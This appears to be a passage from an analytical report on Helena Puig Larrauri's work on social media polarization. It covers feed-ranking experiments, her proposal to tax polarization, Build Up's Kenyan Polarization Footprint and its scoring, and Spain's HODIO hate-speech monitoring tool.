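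Of the participants, 1,256 completed the study. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true benefit of seeing fewer hostile posts could range from almost nothing to about four degrees. The changes had no measurable effect on how much people used X.

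This is good evidence that ranking affects how people feel about their opponents, but it doesn't test bridging, because the extension demoted or added hostile posts rather than looking for posts that both sides liked. One exploratory finding also complicates the 2023 essay. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones.

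The second experiment, led by her co-author Stray, comes closer to her proposal. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to either a normal feed or one of five alternatives. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 election. The researchers measured affective polarization by asking people how warmly they felt towards each party and how comfortable they were having friends in it.

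| Algorithm | What it changed | Effect on affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and curiosity | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 |
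| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044* |
| All five together | | −0.027* |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

The combined effect is very small. For example, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, which the researchers compare with two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States. They found no significant effect on empathy or on support for political violence, the outcome that matters most to a peacebuilder.

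Diverse Approval is the closest to the rule in the example, and it had the smallest effect of the five. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether bridging works, and the true effect could be as large as that of Add News. Raising constructive posts had a clear effect only when the algorithm also lowered toxic ones, although the difference between those two versions was not significant.

Stray and colleagues present the trial as evidence that platforms can reduce polarization without losing engagement. Across all five algorithms combined, people spent about 0.4 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.3 more on X. Users of Diverse Approval instead spent half a minute a day less on X, with no significant change on Facebook or Reddit.

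Both experiments probably understate what a platform could achieve, because they changed feeds only in desktop browsers and only for scattered individuals. This gave people no reason to write different posts, so the essay's main claim about incentives remains untested. Both experiments were also run in the United States, whereas much of Puig Larrauri's work concerns countries with weaker institutions and more recent violence.

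### Her view of AI

Puig Larrauri set out her concerns about AI in November 2025, in her introduction to ICIP's *Peace in the digital age*, a magazine issue that Build Up co-edited. She treats truth as a consensus that gives a society enough common ground to disagree and lasts until someone challenges it constructively. In her view, social media has fragmented truth more than eroded it, because each group now has its own consensus. She expects AI to continue this fragmentation in two ways.

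The first is by weakening journalism and research. Reporters and researchers interview witnesses and understand context in ways that she thinks machines cannot. If AI displaces them, society loses a source of shared knowledge, and AI companies may run short of good training material, though she notes that this last point is debated.

Her example does not fit well with her definition of truth as consensus. A reporter who interviews witnesses to a massacre may prove that the consensus is false, and the report is valuable because it is accurate, whether or not people agree with it. Her worry about losing reporters is easier to defend without that definition.

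Her second concern is that using an AI model to predict what a group would say skips deliberation. When people debate a law or a peace agreement, they question each other's biases, ask for information and work out compromises. Even if the prediction were correct, they would not have the experience of listening to each other, which she considers essential to democracy and peace.

She accepts AI that supports discussion among real people. In the UN's digital dialogues in Libya, AI summarised participants' positions. Stephanie Williams, a former UN special adviser on the country, said the summaries helped press politicians to acknowledge public opinion on difficult issues. Puig Larrauri also approves of the Alliance for Middle East Peace's use of bridging. Build Up's Mersal consultation in Sudan fits the same principle, because the views come from real people.

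The principle also exposes a weakness in the Diverse Approval test. Its designers asked a language model to guess what the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable, rather than counting what members of each party liked. They did not systematically check its guesses. This was practical for an experiment, but a platform that ranked posts this way would be using AI in place of the people it was meant to bring together.

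Puig Larrauri expects AI companies to repeat the mistakes of social media. She wrote that OpenAI had chosen advertising as its primary business model and that others would follow. That was too strong, because OpenAI still earned most of its revenue from subscriptions in 2025. Her broader warning doesn't depend on that claim, since any company that sells advertising gains by holding people's attention, even if it earns more from something else. She insists that none of this is inevitable, because people can regulate these technologies, redesign them or stop using them.

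Her colleague Julie Hawke, Build Up's peacebuilding and research lead, gave a more practical version of the argument in an article for the Kroc Institute (2026). People who work on responsible AI often ask for a "human in the loop", meaning a person checks the system at important stages. Hawke prefers to put "AI in the loop", as a limited tool within a process that people run. Software might flag possible ceasefire violations in satellite images for human review, or sort thousands of consultation responses so facilitators can find minority views as well as common ones.

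Hawke's main example is a hate speech detector for Sudan. Build Up brought Sudanese practitioners together to discuss what counted as hate speech, using posts from the current war, and they trained the detector themselves. A developer could instead have trained one on artificial posts, written the rules without consulting anyone and had another AI check the results. Partners in Kenya who followed Build Up's process for polarizing content were sceptical at first but came to see the tool as their own.

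## Can polarization be measured and taxed, as she proposes?

Researchers can measure signs of polarization on social media, but not yet precisely enough to set the tax, which remains a proposal. In Kenya in 2025, Build Up's Polarization Footprint clearly separated X from four other platforms but could not reliably rank those four.

### Polarization as pollution

The redesigns in the Knight essay depend on companies choosing to adopt them. Puig Larrauri doubted that companies would give up engagement voluntarily, so she wanted to make polarization cost them money. *Societal Divides as a Taxable Negative Externality of Digital Platforms* (Puig Larrauri, 2023) calls polarization a negative externality, a cost that a producer imposes on others and does not pay. When a factory pollutes a river, people downstream bear part of the cost of its goods. Similarly, social media companies earn money from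 attention while everyone else lives with the hostility. A tax would pass that cost back to the companies, as a carbon tax does for emissions.

In ICTworks' *Negative Externalities of Digital Platforms Should Be Taxed* (2023), she compares polarization to industrial pollution. Factories profit from manufacturing, not from pollution, she explains, but cleaning up is expensive. Similarly, platforms profit from engagement, and polarization is a side effect that they struggle to control. She accepts that polarizing content isn't necessarily profitable, because it puts off advertisers, harms a company's reputation and attracts regulators. Her colleague Guy Banim repeated the point two years later in a Build Up report on Europe, written with her guidance.

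This is in tension with her claim, in the same article, that companies have a financial interest in spreading divisive content because it is engaging. The two claims are consistent only if companies can't reduce polarization without losing profitable engagement. Yet in the Facebook test that she and her co-authors cited, visits barely fell. If the loss is usually that small, a modest tax might be enough to change what a company does, but it is harder to argue that companies fail to act because of the cost.

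### Five things a government could tax

The paper considers one direct tax on polarization and four taxes on things that might contribute to it.

| Tax base | Her assessment |
|---|---|
| A platform's polarization footprint | The most direct, but hard to define and measure |
| Large databases used for recommendations | Worth researching |
| Data centres | Inadequate for reducing polarization |
| Data processing | Inadequate for reducing polarization |
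| Data brokerage, the trade in personal data | Inadequate for reducing polarization |

Her two accounts of the paper differ on how many of these she rejected. In Build Up's summary, she describes two as unworkable or inappropriate without naming them. On ICTworks, she finds all of the last three inadequate because they address other problems, such as environmental damage and privacy violations. A data centre uses electricity whether it is storing family photos or ranking political posts, so taxing it gives a company little reason to change how it ranks posts.

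A tax on databases comes closer to taxing polarization because platforms use personal data to decide what each person sees. The rate could rise with the amount of data, so Facebook would pay more for each additional unit than a small app. But platforms use the same data to make recommendations that people find useful, and a tax would discourage those as well as the polarizing ones.

As next steps, she proposed testing ways to measure a platform's footprint and, before anyone taxed large databases, finding out whether targeting people with certain kinds of personal data increases polarization. The work won the Omidyar Network's Future of Data Challenge prize, which led to the footprint project, according to Ashoka's *Data Economy Lab* page.

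### How Build Up measured polarization in Kenya

*Polarization Footprint Method* (Puig Larrauri, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how Build Up recruited people through advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. It aimed for 1,000 participants from each platform, with quotas for age, gender and province. Participants answered a survey, installed an Android app and logged in to the platform where they had seen the advertisement. With their consent, the app collected the first 100 posts in their feed and up to 100 comments on each. Some of these posts could come from friends who had not agreed to take part. Build Up promised to delete all the social media data later.

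The footprint has three parts. One, *attitude polarization*, is the share of posts and comments that attack or stereotype a group, treat its members as interchangeable or less than human, or call for violence. Eight local peacebuilding experts labelled 9,773 randomly selected items. Three of them read each item first, and if any thought it might be polarizing, all eight judged it. The majority decided, and a tie went to the milder label.

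Build Up describes the result as a minimum, partly because of that rule and partly because the experts read only text. On TikTok and YouTube, they judged titles, descriptions and comments but not the videos. However, the score also includes "potentially polarizing" items, a fairly broad category that can cover praising a tribe as smart or repeating a hateful remark in order to report it. The score is a cautious count under Build Up's definition, but someone using a narrower definition would find less polarization.

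*Norm polarization* is the share of polarizing threads in which nobody challenges the hostility. Build Up used the labelled items to train software that searched the rest of the data for polarizing threads. Two experts then read a sample from each platform, aiming for 200 threads, and discarded those the software had misjudged. A comment counted as a challenge if it objected to the hostile language or asked people to calm down, without itself attacking a group.

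*Interaction polarization* measures how far people's feeds fall into separate clusters. For each platform, Build Up took the 100 accounts that appeared in the most participants' feeds and calculated their total correlation:

TC = H(A₁) + H(A₂) + … + H(A₁₀₀) − H(A₁, A₂, …, A₁₀₀)

Here, A₁ represents whether a randomly chosen participant saw the first account, A₂ whether they saw the second, and so on. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is zero if knowing that a person saw one account doesn't help researchers predict which others they saw, and it rises when the same accounts keep appearing together.

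The last term is hard to estimate because a hundred accounts allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far more than 1,000 people can show. Puig Larrauri and colleagues do not explain in the method paper how they dealt with this. Simply counting the combinations in the sample would make the last term too small and the score too high. The error could be greatest where many participants saw the same popular accounts, which is almost the opposite of fragmentation.

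### The results, and how far to trust the ranking

Build Up's *The Kenya Polarization Footprint* gives X the worst score on all three parts.

| Platform | Polarizing threads, at least (95% interval) | Polarizing threads with no challenge | Fragmentation | Three ranks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.52% (0.28–0.95) | 74.58% | 26.90 | 2 + 3 + 1 | 6 |
| Instagram | 0.36% (0.17–0.73) | 77.66% | 31.64 | 1 + 4 + 2 | 7 |
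| TikTok | 0.53% (0.29–0.97) | 73.60% | 35.04 | 3 + 2 + 3 | 8 |
| YouTube | 0.62% (0.35–1.08) | 66.04% | 48.94 | 4 + 1 + 4 | 9 |
| X | 3.83% (3.07–4.78) | 83.02% | 62.48 | 5 + 5 + 5 | 15 |

The total is the sum of the three ranks. Banim's report describes adding the scores instead, but the method paper and the published totals both use ranks. Adding the scores would put TikTok just ahead of Instagram.

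X's attitude score is more than six times as high as any other platform's, and its interval doesn't overlap with theirs. The other four intervals overlap widely. If the experts labelled about the same number of items from each platform, those scores represent roughly seven polarizing items on Instagram, ten each on Facebook and TikTok, and twelve on YouTube, compared with about 75 on X. A few different judgements could change the order of the four lower-scoring platforms.

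A fairer ranking would treat those four platforms as tied on attitude and give each a rank of 2.5. The totals would then be 6.5 for Facebook, 7.5 each for TikTok and YouTube, and 8.5 for Instagram. Instagram would fall from second place to fourth, and X would still be last with 15.

The norm scores, each based on 200 threads per platform, are also uncertain by about six percentage points either way, so the one-point gap between Facebook and TikTok means very little. Even X's last place on norms is uncertain. The method paper describes checks on how the ranking changes under different assumptions, but Build Up did not publish their results with the method or the Kenyan figures.

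Supporters have sometimes made the findings sound stronger than they are. Ashoka writes on its page *The Polarization Footprint* that an average Kenyan reads polarizing content for up to 21 minutes a day. That figure applies to someone who spends nine hours a day on social media, all of it on X. Nine hours on Facebook would give about three minutes. Slachmuijlder writes in Tech and Social Cohesion's *How Polarizing Is Your Feed?* that challenges to hostile posts were especially rare on X and YouTube, but YouTube had the most challenges of the five platforms.

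### What the survey and the feeds disagree about

The survey asked participants about bad experiences on each platform and how warmly they felt towards their own and other parties, ethnic groups and religions. On every platform except YouTube, more than 30% reported a negative experience in the previous four weeks. The answers about X matched its footprint, but those about Facebook and YouTube did not. YouTube's users reported the fewest bad experiences, although it had the second-worst footprint. Facebook had the best footprint, but its users, like those of X, felt more polarized than users of the other platforms.

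Build Up reported the mismatch and planned to investigate it. The two measures may capture different things. An election or a local dispute can make someone hostile even if their feed contains little hostility. People also use several platforms, but the app recorded only one feed per participant.

A footprint doesn't separate a platform's influence from that of its users, which matters for a tax. If X attracts people who want to argue about politics, it could have a high score even with a harmless algorithm. To estimate how much the algorithm adds to the score, researchers would need to compare the same users' normal feeds with feeds ranked in some other way.

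Counting fragmentation raises a further problem, since Puig Larrauri and her co-authors doubted in 2023 that filter bubbles drive polarization for most people. Fragmentation alone determines the published order of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, which would each total 5 without the interaction part.

She could reply that the footprint measures fragmentation, not filter bubbles. A filter bubble hides opposing opinions, whereas fragmentation means that people have few sources in common. This fits her later concern about groups losing a shared sense of truth. But football fans and gospel singers can see different accounts without disliking each other. Fragmentation may be worth reporting separately, but the evidence doesn't justify giving it a third of the weight in a measure of hostility.

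### Objections to the tax

The footprint's ranks would make a poor tax base because they are relative. If every platform halved its polarization, the totals could stay the same, and a company could pay less because a competitor had got worse. A carbon tax is charged on tonnes of carbon, and a polarization tax would need a similar absolute quantity.

Banim (2025), in *Very Large Online Platforms*, suggests something closer to this. Researchers would study each participating EU country, and its government would set the tax from a platform's score and number of users. Suppose a country charged €1 per user for each percentage point of attitude polarization, and Facebook had ten million users there. With its Kenyan score, Facebook would owe €5.2 million, but given the interval around that score, the tax could be anywhere from €2.8 million to €9.5 million. Halving that uncertainty would take about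 four times as many labelled items. Researchers can do that, but nobody has worked out what a percentage point of polarization costs a society.

People also disagree about what counts as polarizing. Build Up publishes its definition and asks local experts to apply it, so others can check and challenge the labels. Some economists avoid the problem by proposing to tax something easier to count. MIT Sloan describes a proposal by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson for a flat 50% tax on companies with more than $500 million in annual digital advertising revenue. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (Belgroun, Michel and Gandon, 2025) proposes taxing the capture of attention. Either tax would make the business model less profitable without requiring a definition of polarization. But a company that made its feed less divisive would owe the same tax unless it also earned less from advertising or captured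 less attention.

On free speech, Puig Larrauri said in an interview reposted by YouMeWe that the footprint need not measure speech at all. It could measure a platform's design instead, such as whether belonging to a group determines what someone sees. But Build Up later created a footprint in which two of the three parts depend on what people write. She gives a better answer on ICTworks, where she explains that the tax would apply to patterns across a whole platform and would not identify individual posts for removal.

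That protects people from direct punishment by the state, but a company would still have a reason to hide posts that raised its tax bill. Under the Kenyan rules, "all police officers are dogs" counts as definitely polarizing, so a government that taxed the attitude score would make it more expensive for platforms to carry angry criticism of its own police. It could lower that risk by excluding public institutions from the protected groups and having an independent body do the measurement. Mark Mutahi, a reader of her article, wanted to tax the people who polarize instead of the platform, but that would tax individuals directly for what they say.

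Enforcement would also be difficult. Companies could try to improve their scores with little effort, for instance by having automated accounts post mild objections under hostile comments. Governments would face pressure from the United States, which has threatened tariffs over existing taxes on digital services. Banim hopes a tax on harm would look less discriminatory than one on revenue. The United States might well object anyway, because American companies own four of the five platforms in the Kenyan study.

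He sees a possible model in the fee the EU charges the largest platforms for supervising them, which is capped at 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. Meta and TikTok challenged even this small charge in court, and the EU had to revise how it calculates the fee.

### Uses in European law and for AI

A footprint could be useful without a tax. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public debate, elections and public security. Banim argues that affective polarization, which the law doesn't name, contributes to several of the listed harms. Auditors could use the footprint to check a company's own assessment, and researchers could repeat the study with data that the law entitles them to request. The European Commission could consider the results when deciding how serious a violation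 was and how much to fine a company.

He also proposes a voluntary code of conduct on polarization, and labels like those for food or energy efficiency, so that people could compare platforms. Public bodies could promise to use the worst-rated platforms less. A rough measure may be good enough for this. The Kenyan data would reasonably support a label that singled out X, as long as it did not distinguish between the other four platforms.

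Banim accepts that researchers still struggle to get data from platforms and that the first audits lacked detail. An article in Tech Policy Press makes the broader criticism that the DSA restricts what companies do but leaves the financial incentive unchanged. This is Puig Larrauri's main reason for wanting a tax in addition to the DSA.

The report's proposal for AI is much less developed. Banim suggests adapting the method to audit AI systems that influence public opinion or decisions, as part of risk assessment under the EU's AI Act. He also wants the UN's new scientific panel on AI to consider whether AI has a polarizing effect that researchers could measure as a footprint.

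Auditors could adapt the attitude part by counting how often a chatbot stereotypes a group, and the norm part by testing whether it challenges a user who does so. They might replace the fragmentation score by checking whether people from different groups get different facts when they ask the same question. But a chatbot's conversations are private and differ for each user, so auditors would have to either ask people to share them or write test questions that may not resemble normal use. Banim doesn't address these choices, and the Kenyan study tested only social media feeds.

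### Spain's "footprint of hate"

In Kenya, a national coalition on free expression and content moderation has begun taking the results to platforms, starting with TikTok, according to Ashoka. Ashoka wants to repeat the study in four more places within two years.

Spain, Puig Larrauri's own country, has come closest to adopting the idea. Ashoka reports that the Spanish prime minister's office invited Build Up to advise it on a "hate and polarization footprint". On 11 March 2026, Pedro Sánchez announced a tool called HODIO, from the Spanish for that phrase. In *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno en la inauguración del I Foro*, Sánchez (2026) compared it with a carbon footprint and promised to publish the results so that people could see which platforms limit hate and which profit from it. He did not mention Build Up, so it is unclear how much of its advice the government used.

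HODIO covers the same five platforms as the Kenyan study but measures only how much hate speech they carry and how far they spread it. It uses public content instead of feeds that volunteers share. It is not a tax, although Sánchez said the measurements would have consequences and that his government also wanted to make algorithmic amplification of hate a crime.

It also matters who does the measuring. OBERAXE, the government's observatory on racism and xenophobia, runs the tool. The European Conservative's *Spain Introduces HODIO To Monitor Social Media Content* (2026) reported concerns about political control over public debate. Sánchez gave critics some grounds for these concerns in the same speech by saying that the political use of hate in Spain was completely one-sided and that some relied on it to win elections. Even a careful ranking will look partisan if it comes from a government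 that has already blamed one side.

The method is also still developing. In *Análisis social de la propagación el discurso de odio en redes sociales*, the observatory OBERAXE asks for a researcher to help define how to study the spread of hate speech and to set out the limits on access to platform data. HODIO should publish a ranking every six months, but Serra (2026), in *HODIO launch does not name catalanophobia category*, still described the rankings as due on 29 August 2026.
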